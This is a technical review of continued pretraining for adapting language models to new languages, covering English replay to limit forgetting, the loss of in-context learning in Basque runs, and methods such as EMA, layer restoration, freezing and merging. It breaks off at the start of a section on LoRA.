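Continued pretraining on another language usually makes a model somewhat worse in English. Developers mix English text into the training data to limit this decline. Experiments on Basque, Arabic and Indonesian suggest that this English text can also improve the model's performance in the new language.

### How much ability a model loses

Fujii and colleagues tested Swallow in English and Japanese before and after training on a mix that was 10% English. The table shows percent accuracy on the English tests, with the Japanese average in the last row.

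| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 62.7 → 48.4 | 72.6 → 58.5 | 82.4 → 77.6 |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 35.8 → 31.8 | 37.6 → 35.0 | 42.8 → 42.2 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 58.6 → 53.1 | 61.5 → 56.6 | 67.4 → 64.6 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2) | 32.1 → 31.3 | 36.8 → 34.1 | 37.7 → 37.5 |
| Pronoun resolution (XWINO) | 90.5 → 88.2 | 91.4 → 90.8 | 92.9 → 92.0 |
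| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 14.1 → 11.3 | 24.0 → 20.4 | 52.8 → 48.7 |
| English average | 49.0 → 44.0 | 54.0 → 49.2 | 62.7 → 60.4 |
| Japanese average | 32.0 → 39.4 | 39.6 → 46.3 | 48.3 → 55.3 |

TriviaQA scores fell most at every model size and account for about half of the drop in the English average at 7B and 13B. TriviaQA requires a model to recall facts from memory, whereas SQuAD2 supplies a passage that may contain the answer, and the 7B model lost only 0.8 points on SQuAD2. The smaller models therefore mainly became worse at recalling English facts. The 70B model lost much less on TriviaQA, but its arithmetic score fell by 4.1 points, slightly more than the smaller models' scores did. Its size may not be the only reason it kept more of its English ability, because Fujii and colleagues also trained it at half the learning rate.

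More recent adaptations often lose less English ability, but a large share of English data doesn't always prevent loss. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes a run of 120 billion tokens, 55% of them English and the rest in Indian languages. On the knowledge test MILU, seven Indian languages gained between 6.7 and 14.4 points, but English fell from 65.6% to 63.9% and Hindi from 53.1% to 51.4%. With that much English in the mix, a shortage of English text probably doesn't explain the drop in English. The base model knew English and Hindi best, so the new text in those languages may have been worse than its original training data.

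*Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for OLMoE, an English-centric model that uses only part of its network for each token. After training on 35 billion tokens of multilingual text, its perplexity and scores on a grammar test improved in the other languages and got slightly worse in English. *Bridging Linguistic Gaps* (2026) reports no meaningful loss of English ability in an adapted Llama 3 8B and attributes this partly to the English text in its training mix. But it compared the adapted model with its base after both had received the same instruction tuning, which may have hidden a small loss.

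All of these runs included some English. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what happens without replay. They adapted Qwen3.5 and Nemotron models to German on roughly 12 billion tokens, using either German alone or a mix with 32% replay. The replayed text came from NVIDIA's pretraining corpus for Nemotron, which includes code, mathematics and other languages as well as English. Each cell in the table gives the result without replay, then with it. The last column is the average drop across tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual ability.

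| Model | Loss on German | Rise in loss on general text | Drop in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.793 / 1.807 | 0.419 / 0.019 | 10.8 / 3.9 |
| Nemotron-30B | 1.812 / 1.818 | 0.437 / 0.130 | 5.0 / 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1.777 / 1.753 | 0.483 / 0.027 | 9.1 / 4.4 |

Replay prevented most of the rise in general loss and more than half of the drop in accuracy. It had almost no negative effect on German performance, even though the models with replay trained on about a third less German text. One likely reason is that the German corpus was small. Without replay, the models went through it about two and a half times, so the replayed text mostly replaced repeated German text. Thede and colleagues ran each condition only once, so we can conclude little from the small differences in German loss.

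For the Qwen models, replay almost eliminated the rise in general loss, but accuracy still fell by about 4 points. Alibaba hasn't released Qwen's training data, so NVIDIA's corpus was only a substitute. A model can evidently keep predicting substitute text well while losing abilities that the text doesn't exercise, so developers who replay such text need to check task scores as well as loss.

### Basque with and without English

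Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, studied how English training text affects ability in the target language. They trained Llama 2 7B on a Basque corpus of 4.7 billion tokens, once alone and once in a mix that was 20% English. Basque made up less than 0.005% of Llama 2's pretraining data. Both runs trained all the weights for 10,000 steps and kept the original tokenizer. At about 1 million tokens per step, the Basque-only run went through the Basque corpus about 2.2 times and the mixed run about 1.8 times.

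The two models predicted Basque text about equally well, with a perplexity of 3.35 for the model trained with English data and 3.58 for the Basque-only model. But on four sets of multiple-choice questions written in Basque, the model trained with English averaged 34.1% and the Basque-only model 28.9%, where guessing gives 25.6%. On a Basque translation of the MGSM arithmetic problems, the model trained with English scored 9.6%, the Basque-only model 1.9%, and the base model 2.4%.

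A multiple-choice test with solved examples in the prompt measures in-context learning as well as knowledge of Basque. Elhady and colleagues built a test called Copain to measure in-context learning separately. Its prompts contain only short lists of numbers or letters, with no instructions in any language. For example, a prompt might show "12, 40, 7: 40" and "63, 5, 28: 63", followed by "31, 9, 54:". The model has to infer that the answer is the largest number, 54. Other Copain tasks ask for the smallest or middle number, the only even or odd number, or the letter that comes first or last in the alphabet.

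The table gives task accuracy in the target language and Copain accuracy in percent, for the base model and then for the models adapted with and without English data.

| Base model and language | Perplexity, with / without English | Task accuracy, base / with / without | Copain, base / with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 3.35 / 3.58 | 27.4 / 34.1 / 28.9 | 44.7 / 43.4 / 20.1 |
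| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 / 2.79 | 29.5 / 42.5 / 35.2 | 49.2 / 47.8 / 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 1.73 / 1.82 | 42.3 / 55.8 / 54.8 | 41.3 / 42.0 / 41.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 1.52 / 1.48 | 42.2 / 49.4 / 46.0 | 51.9 / 50.2 / 43.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 2.09 / 2.12 | 32.5 / 34.3 / 32.7 | 44.7 / 32.6 / 23.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 / 3.05 | 26.7 / 30.8 / 26.9 | 44.7 / 30.8 / 27.3 |

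Including English raised task accuracy in all six comparisons, while perplexity was lower with English in three and higher in three. The accuracy gain was over 7 points for Llama 2 13B but only 0.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Elhady and colleagues conclude that English helps most when the base model is weak in the target language, because the change in training text is then more abrupt. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 don't quite fit this explanation, since they started with almost the same accuracy in Basque, yet Gemma 2 gained more from English, at 3.4 points.

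A model that picked a random item from each list would score about 31% on Copain, since five of the seven tasks use lists of three items and two use lists of four. The Basque-only Llama 2 7B scored well below that, so it must often have failed even to copy an item from the list. But the Arabic and Indonesian models trained with English data also scored no better than random picking. English data therefore preserved in-context learning in the Basque runs but mostly failed to do so in the Arabic and Indonesian runs, although it still improved task accuracy there.

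### The collapse at the start of training

The Basque-only model lost its in-context learning ability within the first few steps, as its Copain score fell nearly to zero. The score then slowly recovered to 20.1%. When the training data included English, the score declined slightly over the first 2,000 steps and then stayed almost constant. Perplexity on Basque fell almost identically in both runs.

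The damage appeared much later in accuracy on the Basque questions. The models trained with and without English data scored about the same until around step 3,000. Between steps 2,000 and 4,000, the model trained with English gained about 8 points, while the Basque-only model never had a similar gain.

To find out when the damage began, Elhady and colleagues looked at the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters A to D. Over N questions, the perplexity of the correct answers is

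exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(correct letter | examples, question)),

and they calculated the perplexity of the wrong answers in the same way. If a model knows that the answer is one of four letters but has no idea which, it gives each a probability of 1/4 and both perplexities are 4. As it learns to answer, the perplexity of wrong letters should rise while that of correct letters stays low.

Without English, both perplexities rose sharply in the first few steps and stayed higher than in the run that included English, with a smaller gap between them. The Basque-only model was probably assigning much of its probability to text other than the four letters, which suggests that it could no longer identify what kind of answer the prompt called for. Its test scores may therefore understate its knowledge of Basque facts. Fine-tuning the models on the question format could have shown whether they do, but Elhady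 and colleagues didn't try this.

By step 100, the Basque-only model's weights had moved 7 times as far from their original values as those of the model also trained on English, and by step 1,000, 15 times as far. Elhady and colleagues conclude that the sudden switch of language pushes the weights away from values that support in-context learning.

The timing fits this explanation, but the size of the early weight change is puzzling. The paper reports that the Basque-only model's weights moved further in the first 10 steps than the other model's did in the whole run. The learning rate was supposed to rise over the first 1,000 steps, so at step 10 it should have been about 1% of its peak. With the usual optimizers, ten steps at such low learning rates shouldn't move the weights that far.

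### Preventing the collapse with little or no English

If the damage happens at the start of training, the model may need English data only during that period. Elhady and colleagues tested this by including English in the first 1,000 steps and training on the target language alone for the remaining 9,000. On the Basque multiple-choice tests, the 7B model reached 35.1%, compared with 34.1% when English stayed in the mix throughout. The 13B model reached 42.4%, compared with 42.5%. Arabic accuracy was also about the same, while Indonesian accuracy was 1.7 points lower. If English made up 20% of the text in the early steps, as in the full mix, it came to 2% of all training tokens.

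Another method used no English at all. It limits the movement of the weights with an exponential moving average (EMA), which repeatedly pulls them back toward their earlier values. Every η steps, the new weights become

θₜ = α θₜ₋η + (1 − α) θ′ₜ,

where θ′ₜ are the weights that ordinary training has just produced and θₜ₋η are the weights from η steps earlier. Elhady and colleagues set α to 0.92 and usually applied the average after every step (η = 1). The weights then move only 8% of the way to where ordinary training would have put them.

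With EMA, the 7B model trained only on Basque reached 34.9% on the multiple-choice tests and 42.7% on Copain, about the same as the model trained with English data. It scored 5.6% on the Basque arithmetic problems, between the models trained with and without English data. In Arabic, EMA preserved in-context learning better than English data did (42.8% against 32.6% on Copain) but gave slightly lower task accuracy. Combining EMA with English data early in training lowered the 7B model's Basque accuracy to about 33%, perhaps because the two together restricted learning too much.

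The EMA results conflict with another experiment by Elhady and colleagues. With η = 1, the formula has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 0.08, which would lower its peak from 10⁻⁴ to 8 × 10⁻⁶. In preliminary runs on Basque alone, they had tried a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is nearly the same. That model scored 27.4% on the Basque tests and 29.4% on Copain, and its perplexity was 8.29, compared with 2.98 for EMA. The preliminary runs may have differed in some other way, or the averaging may not have worked exactly as the formula describes. Until someone explains the conflict, including English data early in training is the better-supported remedy.

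Elhady and colleagues also tried training only small added matrices (LoRA) on Basque alone. This kept the Copain score at 39.6%, so the model could still learn from examples, but it scored only 28.0% on the Basque tests, barely above the base model. They suggest that LoRA restricted the weights too much for the model to learn the language properly. But the model predicted Basque text fairly well, with a perplexity of 3.68, compared with 3.58 for full training. Preserving in-context learning is evidently not enough to make a model good at tasks in the new language. Freezing some of the weights and merging the adapted model with its base also limit how far a model changes.

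### How much English to include

The right amount of English data depends on whether the developer wants to preserve general skills or English knowledge. Inferring a task from examples is a general skill that doesn't depend on knowing facts in any particular language, and the Basque runs suggest that a little English data at the start of continued pretraining can protect it. Elhady and colleagues didn't test the models on English questions, so their results don't show whether this early data also preserves English knowledge.

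Swallow's results suggest that factual knowledge is harder to preserve than in-context learning. The 7B model lost 14.3 points on TriviaQA even though English made up 10% of its data throughout continued pretraining. But it improved on most of its Japanese tests, which also rely on examples in the prompt, so it had evidently kept enough in-context learning to use those examples. The English data may also have been a poor match for trivia, since half of it was scientific papers.

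A model can lose other abilities more than factual knowledge. Without replay, Qwen3.5-9B got worse in all four areas that Thede and colleagues tested, with the largest drops in common sense and multilingual ability and a drop of about 10 points in reasoning. Replay can protect only the abilities that the replayed text exercises, so a developer who cares about English reasoning should include text that involves reasoning as well as general web pages.

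Zheng and colleagues tested the widest range of English shares. When they adapted their 1.4B model to Chinese without any English data, its loss on English text rose from 2.40 to 3.68 (a rise in perplexity from about 11 to 40). They then tried mixes with 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80% English. In each case, the English loss rose at first and then fell, eventually below its starting value. The Chinese loss depended almost entirely on how much compute went to Chinese text. They recommend an English share of 5% to 30% in one place and 10% to 30% in another.

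With 30% English in the mix, a developer still needs a run about 1.43 times as long to train on the same amount of Chinese. The recovery of English may also be specific to lightly trained models like this one, which still had much to learn from more English. The 34% replay that Goffinet and colleagues calculated for French is slightly above the range that Zheng and colleagues recommend.

A fixed share may also waste replay at times when the model is forgetting little. Thede and colleagues therefore developed a method that chooses the share during training. At each step, it draws German and general text in equal amounts and scores every sequence as

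ρ(x) = current loss on x − reference loss on x.

For German text, the reference is a copy of the model already trained on German alone, so a high score means the model still has something to learn. For general text, the reference is the original model, so a high score means the model has forgotten something. The model then trains on the highest-scoring half of the sequences.

The method used no replay at first and gradually raised it to 19–32% of the text by the end of training. This looks like the opposite of the Basque result, where English was needed at the start. The method has to begin without replay because a model can't have forgotten anything before its first update, but a sudden collapse should have raised the share quickly. The most plausible explanation is that the Qwen and Nemotron models already knew German well, so the change of text was less abrupt than it was for Llama 2 and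 Basque. General loss may also be a poor measure of damage to in-context learning.

Choosing the replay share automatically didn't clearly preserve abilities better than a fixed share. Qwen3.5-9B lost 6.1 points on the tests with the automatic method and 3.9 points with a constant 32% share, while Nemotron-30B lost 2.7 and 2.3 points, respectively. The automatic method also requires a separate model trained on German and extra computation to score the text. For most developers, a constant share of 10% to 30% from the first step is simpler, and it also covers the early period when Llama 2 lost its in-context learning.

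## Where adaptation changes the network

Continued pretraining usually updates every weight in a model, but some updates matter much more than others. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, called its hidden state, and a feed-forward block, which then transforms each vector separately.

### Three stages of processing

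In a common account, a multilingual model works in three stages. Early layers assemble tokens into words and map them to representations that many languages share. Middle layers compute on these representations, and late layers turn the result into words in the output language. If this is right, a sentence and its translation should have similar hidden states in the middle of the network and less similar ones near both ends.

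Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, found roughly this pattern with translated sentences in 31 languages. They tested Aya Expanse 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. In a two-dimensional map of Aya's hidden states, languages formed separate clusters in the first and last layers but overlapped in the middle, where Chinese lay close to French. They also correlated each neuron's activations on text in language a with its activations on the translations in language b, and averaged over the d neurons in a layer:

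ANC(a, b) = (1/d) Σ corr(fᵢ(text in a), fᵢ(text in b)).

The correlations were strong between languages with plenty of training text and weaker when one of the two had little. They were also higher between languages from the same family or region. A model trained on little text in a language may therefore have to learn part of that language's connection to the shared representations during adaptation.

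Similar hidden states don't prove that the model uses what they share. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* offers stronger evidence, because it reports interventions on the middle layers. Changing the shared representations using one type of input predictably altered the output for other types, including other languages, arithmetic and code.

A model's hidden states for two languages can also be highly similar when it doesn't understand one of them. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) compares English with seven other languages using the average of each sentence's hidden states. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, the cosine similarity was close to 0.9 for all seven. One of them was Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, which Gemma translated into English with a BLEU score of 1.2, compared with 35.4 for German.

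### Whether the middle layers work in English

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix U to the hidden state h of an intermediate layer, as if it were the last:

p = softmax(U h).

The most probable tokens decoded from an intermediate layer suggest what the model would output if it stopped there. In Llama 2, these tokens are often English even when the model is translating between two other languages, which led some researchers to conclude that such models work in English internally.

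Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared this method with two others on the same hidden states. The tuned lens first applies a map fitted for each layer, p = softmax(U(A h + b)), which predicts the final hidden state from the intermediate one. The other method doesn't decode any words. It fits a Gaussian cluster N with mean μ and covariance Σ to the hidden states of each language, and then calculates the probability that h belongs to language ℓ:

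q(ℓ) = π(ℓ) N(h; μ(ℓ), Σ(ℓ)) / (the sum of the same product over all candidate languages),

where π(ℓ) is the cluster's weight.

On exam questions in languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the tuned lens or the clusters did. In Llama 3.1, for example, it still showed a strong English signal at depths where the clusters already favored the language of the question. The tuned lens may understate English, though, because a map trained to predict the final state can replace intermediate evidence with the language of the output.

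When translating between languages other than English, Llama 2 7B assigned a fairly high probability to the English word. The probability was lower in Aya-23 8B, a more multilingual model, and lower still in Apertus 8B. This evidence supports the claim that English words are easy to decode from Llama 2's hidden states, but it doesn't show that multilingual models in general translate everything into English first.

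The logit lens is a poor tool for comparing a base model with its adapted version, because continued pretraining usually changes the output matrix as well as the hidden states. A shift from English to Japanese in the decoded words could come from either change.

### Neurons that respond to one language

Another approach is to look for neurons that are active mainly on text in one language. A widely used method, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, records the share p(ℓ) of tokens in each language ℓ on which a neuron is active. It then rescales these shares so that they sum to one and computes their entropy:

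P(ℓ) = p(ℓ) / Σ p(k), and H = −Σ P(ℓ) ln P(ℓ).

A low H means a neuron's activity is concentrated in few languages. Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of Japanese tokens and 1% of English ones. With only these two languages, H is about 0.11, compared with 0.69 for a neuron equally active on both.

The number of language-specific neurons is a poor indicator of how well a model knows a language. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports that English had the fewest in every model tested, while Quechua, Swahili and Tamil had very high proportions in some. The paper suggests that English has few because it dominated pretraining, which spread its features across the network.

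A neuron that is active only on Thai might help the model produce Thai, or it might merely respond to Thai letters. Testing this requires an intervention. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) separates the two steps for Hindi and Spanish. It breaks hidden states down into features z and calculates how much more active feature j is on target-language text than on the matching English text:

selectivity(j) = mean z(j) on target text − mean z(j) on English text.

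It then increases the feature by an amount α and measures how much this shifts the model toward the target language. It divides the shift by α and takes the median over three values of α to get the strength of the effect. A feature with high selectivity but no effect only indicates which language is present.

### How far the weights move

The distance between the weights before and after adaptation is easy to compute but hard to interpret. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, continued pretraining a small Qwen model on 200,000 Tibetan texts. (They name Qwen2.5-3B as the model they trained and Qwen3-4B as the one whose weights they analyzed.) For each of 435 sets of weights, they calculated

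‖W(after) − W(before)‖,

the square root of the summed squared changes. The embedding and output matrices changed most, followed by feed-forward matrices in the middle and late layers. The largest change was 28.6 and the median 0.89.

Chen and colleagues conclude that adaptation concentrates in these places, but the ranking partly reflects the size of the matrices. If the weights in every matrix move by the same amount on average, a matrix's distance grows with the square root of its number of weights. The embedding matrix in either Qwen model has 14 to 16 times as many weights as one feed-forward matrix, so its distance would be nearly four times as large. Attention matrices rank lower than feed-forward matrices for the same reason, since they are smaller.

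*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) compares feed-forward matrices of equal size in Llama 3.1 8B after sparse fine-tuning for Nepali. In later layers, the matrices that write results back to the hidden state had changed 3 to 5 times as much as those that read from it. Language-specific neurons were also most common in these layers. This correlation doesn't show that the model needed the larger changes to learn Nepali.

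A more direct test is to undo a change and see whether performance drops. *Diffract* did this after continued pretraining on subjects such as mathematics and code. Removing up to 60% of the updates to attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, caused no measurable loss. Restoring the least important heads to their pretrained weights raised benchmark accuracy by up to 4%, so some of the training had hurt performance. Large weight changes can also accompany damage in language adaptation, as they did when Elhady and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Basque without English.

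### Exchanging parts of base and adapted models

In *Disentangling Continued Pre-Training*, Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026) used such replacements to study language adaptation across diverse language families, scripts, model sizes and architectures. They conclude that adaptation is selective. The shared representations with which a model solves tasks, which they call the semantic hub, survive continued pretraining, while the layers that connect this hub to text adjust to the new distribution of tokens. In *Irish-based Large Language Model with Extreme Low-Resource Settings in Machine Translation*, Tran (2024) had also attributed language understanding and task reasoning to different layers.

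The evidence for a preserved hub comes from layer swapping, which replaces layers in either the base or the adapted model with the corresponding layers of the other. If the adapted model's new abilities depend on the changes in a set of layers, restoring the base model's layers should lower its scores. In one case, Tran and colleagues swapped half of the parameters and performance fell by only 0.3%.

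The swapped layers were therefore nearly interchangeable on the tasks tested. We would expect this if the hub survives, but also if training had barely changed the layers, so the swap doesn't establish that they hold meaning independent of language. Task scores might also not reflect a loss of fluency or of rare words.

Tran and colleagues report that attention weights changed more than feed-forward weights, and that these changes correlated more strongly with language-specific neurons. They also report that replacing the attention components substantially reduced performance. The replacement is the only intervention among these results and the main support for their conclusion that attention "routes" the adaptation. Since swapping half of the parameters did so little harm, the attention changes that matter are probably concentrated in the layers left in place.

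Attention plausibly plays an important role because it is the only block that combines information from different tokens, which a model must do to assemble words from fragments and follow a new word order. However, the blocks of an adapted model have trained together, so replacing its attention could hurt partly because the remaining feed-forward blocks no longer fit the inputs they receive. Training only one type of block from the start avoids this mismatch. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of cross-lingual fine-tuning in which updates to attention proved much more important than updates to feed-forward blocks.

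Damage can also begin in the layers near the input. When Wilie and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual models on mathematics problems in a single language, the alignment between languages broke down in the early layers and performance in other languages fell. Freezing these layers, along with the embedding and output matrices, preserved the alignment and improved results in other languages. However, those models had already learned the languages involved, and the early layers probably need to change when a model learns a new one.

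### How adaptation changes the structure of Japanese sentences

An average over a sentence hides how its tokens relate to one another. Sakajo and colleagues therefore represented each sentence as a tree, separately for every layer. They defined the similarity between tokens i and j as

A(i, j) = 1 / (1 + ‖h(i) − h(j)‖), for i earlier than j,

and built the tree with the greatest total similarity. Since links run only from earlier to later tokens, this amounts to attaching each token to the most similar token before it. The trees describe distances between hidden states and are not grammatical analyses.

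The distance between two trees is the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other, ignoring which words the tokens stand for, divided by the length of the longer sentence. For example, a four-token tree is a chain if each token after the first attaches to the one just before it, and a star if the last three all attach to the first. Turning the chain into the star takes two deletions and two insertions, so the distance is 4/4 = 1.

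Sakajo and colleagues applied this method to 997 translated sentences, comparing Qwen3 8B Base with Qwen3 Swallow 8B, a version of it adapted through continued pretraining on Japanese. The trees for Japanese sentences differed between the two models, but the distances from English to Japanese and from English to Chinese stayed about the same. Cosine similarity between languages also changed little. They conclude that adaptation reorganizes the model's internal representation of the target language while preserving that language's relationship to others.

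The preserved distance is limited evidence because Japanese trees can change and remain equally far from English ones. The distance is also a poor guide to ability. Average perplexity on Japanese fell from 17.8 to 14.1, while on Chinese it rose from 51.0 to 91.0 even though the distance between English and Chinese had barely changed. Perplexity on Chinese varied enormously between sentences, so a few may account for much of the rise. The study also examined only one model, adapted to one language, and didn't alter any part of the network to test whether the new structure improves performance on Japanese.

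### Whether the results agree across models and scripts

Tran and colleagues describe the same selective adaptation across diverse scripts. The structural study also suggests that script isn't the main barrier between languages. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, Japanese and Chinese trees were about as close to English trees as German trees were. Guarani and Jinghpaw trees were further away, although both languages use the Latin alphabet.

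But tokenization may explain much of that gap. Gemma's tokenizer produces an average of 27 tokens for an English sentence and 55 for its Jinghpaw translation. Turning one tree into the other therefore takes at least 28 insertions, so the distance is at least 0.51 regardless of the trees' structure. For German, which averages 35 tokens, the minimum is 0.23.

The relative importance of attention and feed-forward blocks is less settled. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had become worse at a task that requires telling inputs apart. In OLMo 2, restoring the base model's feed-forward blocks in the first 16 layers brought this ability back almost completely, while restoring the attention blocks did so only partly. In Apertus, restoring either type alone in the first eight layers had an effect of about 0.2 on the paper's measure, compared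 with 0.59 for restoring both. Replacing one type at a time can therefore understate their combined effect. These results show that the relative importance of the two types can vary between model families, but they don't contradict Tran and colleagues, because instruction tuning differs from learning a language.

Mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward blocks, fit the three-stage account less well. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* found that after multilingual continued pretraining, OLMoE used similar experts for different languages in its early and middle layers, and that specialization appeared mainly in the final layers. Early layers can still represent languages differently while routing their tokens to the same experts.

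The boundaries between the stages also depend on the type of attention. Many recent models are hybrids that replace most attention layers with recurrent ones, which compress earlier text into a running summary. Bandarkar and colleagues compared four hybrids with similar models that have no recurrent layers, measuring how closely English hidden states matched those of 13 other languages. In the models without recurrent layers, the match rose smoothly toward the middle layers and declined near the end. In the hybrids, it changed abruptly around the layers with full attention, most sharply at the first. Developers who want to freeze or swap the middle layers of a hybrid such as Qwen3.5 therefore can't assume that the boundaries found in Llama models apply.

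## Freezing, regularizing and merging existing weights

A model forgets because training changes its weights, so a developer can protect old abilities by limiting those changes. This doesn't make the model larger. However, the weights also have to change for the model to learn the new language.

### Restoring a few layers after training

In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) looked for layers whose changes do more harm than good. They continued pretraining Gemma 3 4B on 32 languages from five families (Slavic, Germanic, Indic, Austronesian and Romance), using a 5-billion-token corpus for each family. They trained one joint model on all five corpora and a separate model for each family.

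Joint training lowered the average perplexity in the 32 languages from 10.2 to 7.2, but accuracy on the Belebele reading test fell from 69.9% to 60.2%. To find the layers responsible, Ahuja and Blevins gave a group of layers G a blend of old and new weights and left the rest of the adapted model alone:

θ_G(α) = θ_G(old) + α [θ_G(new) − θ_G(old)].

At α = 0, the group has its old weights. The experiments first varied α for large groups, then fully restored six adjacent layers at a time. The model's 34 layers are numbered from 0.

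They measured translation with ChrF, which compares short sequences of characters, usually one to six long, in the output and in a reference translation. If P is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output, then

ChrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R).

This counts R more heavily than P, so omissions lower the score more than additions. A word with the wrong ending still gets partial credit. If the output has the Slovene form "mačke" where the reference has "mačka", three of the four two-character sequences match, while BLEU compares whole words and finds no match.

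| Layers restored in the joint model | Reading comprehension (points) | Translation (ChrF) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.3 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.0 |

Restoring layers 10 to 15 recovered more than half of the lost comprehension but made translation worse. Restoring layers 27 to 32 ruined translation but hardly affected comprehension, probably because the comprehension test was multiple-choice and didn't require the model to write in the language.

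Restoring layers 28 to 33 caused less than half as large a loss as the 18.5 points lost by restoring layers 27 to 32, even though it also removed what the final layer had learned. Much of the larger loss may therefore come from a mismatch between the restored layers and the adapted final layer, so it doesn't show that all of this translation ability sits in layers 27 to 32.

Part of the apparent gain in translation is probably a gain in producing usable output. The base model scored 35.5 from Samoan into English but only 28.2 from Spanish, which can't reflect how well it knows the two languages. The scoring kept only the first line of each output, so the base model probably lost points for the form of its answers. Joint training also raised scores into English from 31.8 to 51.3 for 22 related languages that weren't in the training data, while scores from English into those languages stayed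 at about 34. Restoring layers 10 to 15 also mostly hurt translation into English (a loss of 6.4 points, compared with 0.5 in the other direction), so the output problem may partly have returned.

### Protecting the same layers during training

Ahuja and Blevins then tested whether protecting layers during training works better than repairing them afterwards. The simplest method is layer freezing, which trains every layer except those in G. A softer method, called L2-SP, trains everything but adds a penalty on distance from the old weights:

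L = L(next token) + λ Σ ‖θ_l − θ_l(old)‖², with the sum over the layers l in G and λ = 0.05.

The penalty pulls a weight back harder the further it has moved from its original value. Unlike freezing, the penalty requires keeping a copy of the old weights in memory.

They applied both methods to the family models and compared them with restoring the same layers after ordinary training. They also averaged the weights of the five family models (souping). In the table, the protected layers are 10 to 15 for perplexity and comprehension and 5 to 10 for translation, which were the best choices for the joint model.

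| Model | Perplexity | Comprehension, trained languages (%) | Comprehension, related languages (%) | Translation (ChrF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.19 | 69.9 | 65.2 | 33.3 |
| Joint | 7.20 | 60.2 | 53.0 | 53.7 |
| Joint, layers restored | 7.55 | 66.1 | 58.2 | 54.7 |
| Family models | 7.30 | 69.6 | 62.6 | 44.1 |
| Family, layers restored | 7.62 | 71.2 | 63.6 | 45.2 |
| Family, layers frozen | 7.56 | 71.1 | 63.6 | 43.1 |
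| Family, distance penalty | 7.58 | 71.3 | 63.8 | 42.7 |
| Average of the five family models | 9.06 | 71.1 | 64.7 | 47.3 |

Freezing, the penalty and restoration scored within 0.2 points of one another on comprehension and slightly above the base model, though protecting the layers made perplexity slightly worse. Restoration is the most practical of the three because it needs no new training run. In related languages outside the training data, all three still scored below the base model.

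Restoration improved the joint model by 5.9 points but the family models, which had lost very little, by only 1.6. The joint model had also trained at 2.5 times the learning rate and for up to three times as many steps, so a lower learning rate and fewer steps might have prevented some of the damage that restoration repaired.

For translation, restoring layers 5 to 10 after training helped on average, while freezing or penalizing the same layers hurt. Most of the drop came from the Romance model, whose score fell from 54.9 to 49.5 with freezing and 48.5 with the penalty. The Germanic and Indic models improved slightly. Ahuja and Blevins suggest that fixing layers may prevent changes useful for translation and alter how the other layers adapt.

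These averages also include the Austronesian model, which returned nothing for 57.5% of translation prompts in one evaluation and 38.9% in another. Its score differed by 4.7 points between the two. Restoring layers 27 to 32 had done much harm in the joint model, but in the Austronesian model it cut empty outputs to 7.0% and raised the score from 29.7 to 40.3, although perplexity rose from 6.75 to 7.95. The layers that need protecting may therefore differ even between two models adapted from the same base.

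Averaging the family models gives

θ = θ(old) + (1/5) Σ [θ_f − θ(old)],

so each family's changes count for only a fifth. The average kept about 39% of the family models' improvement in perplexity, but its comprehension was as good as with any other method. Belebele evidently rewards preserving what Gemma already knew more than learning the languages better.

A distance penalty can also treat some weights as more important than others. *Cross-lingual Lifelong Learning* (2022), which trains a model on a task in one language after another, uses elastic weight consolidation:

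penalty = λ Σ F_j (θ_j − θ_j(old))².

F_j, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the loss on earlier languages changes with weight j, and it requires storing another number for every weight. In *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models*, Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues (2024) ruled out keeping old and new weights in memory together because it takes too many computing resources. They chose which layers to freeze by comparing the weights before and after English instruction tuning, and report that freezing these layers improved multilingual instruction tuning.

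### Low-rank updates

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts the form of a change instead of its location. It leaves a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns fixed and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows:

W(new) = W(old) + s B A,

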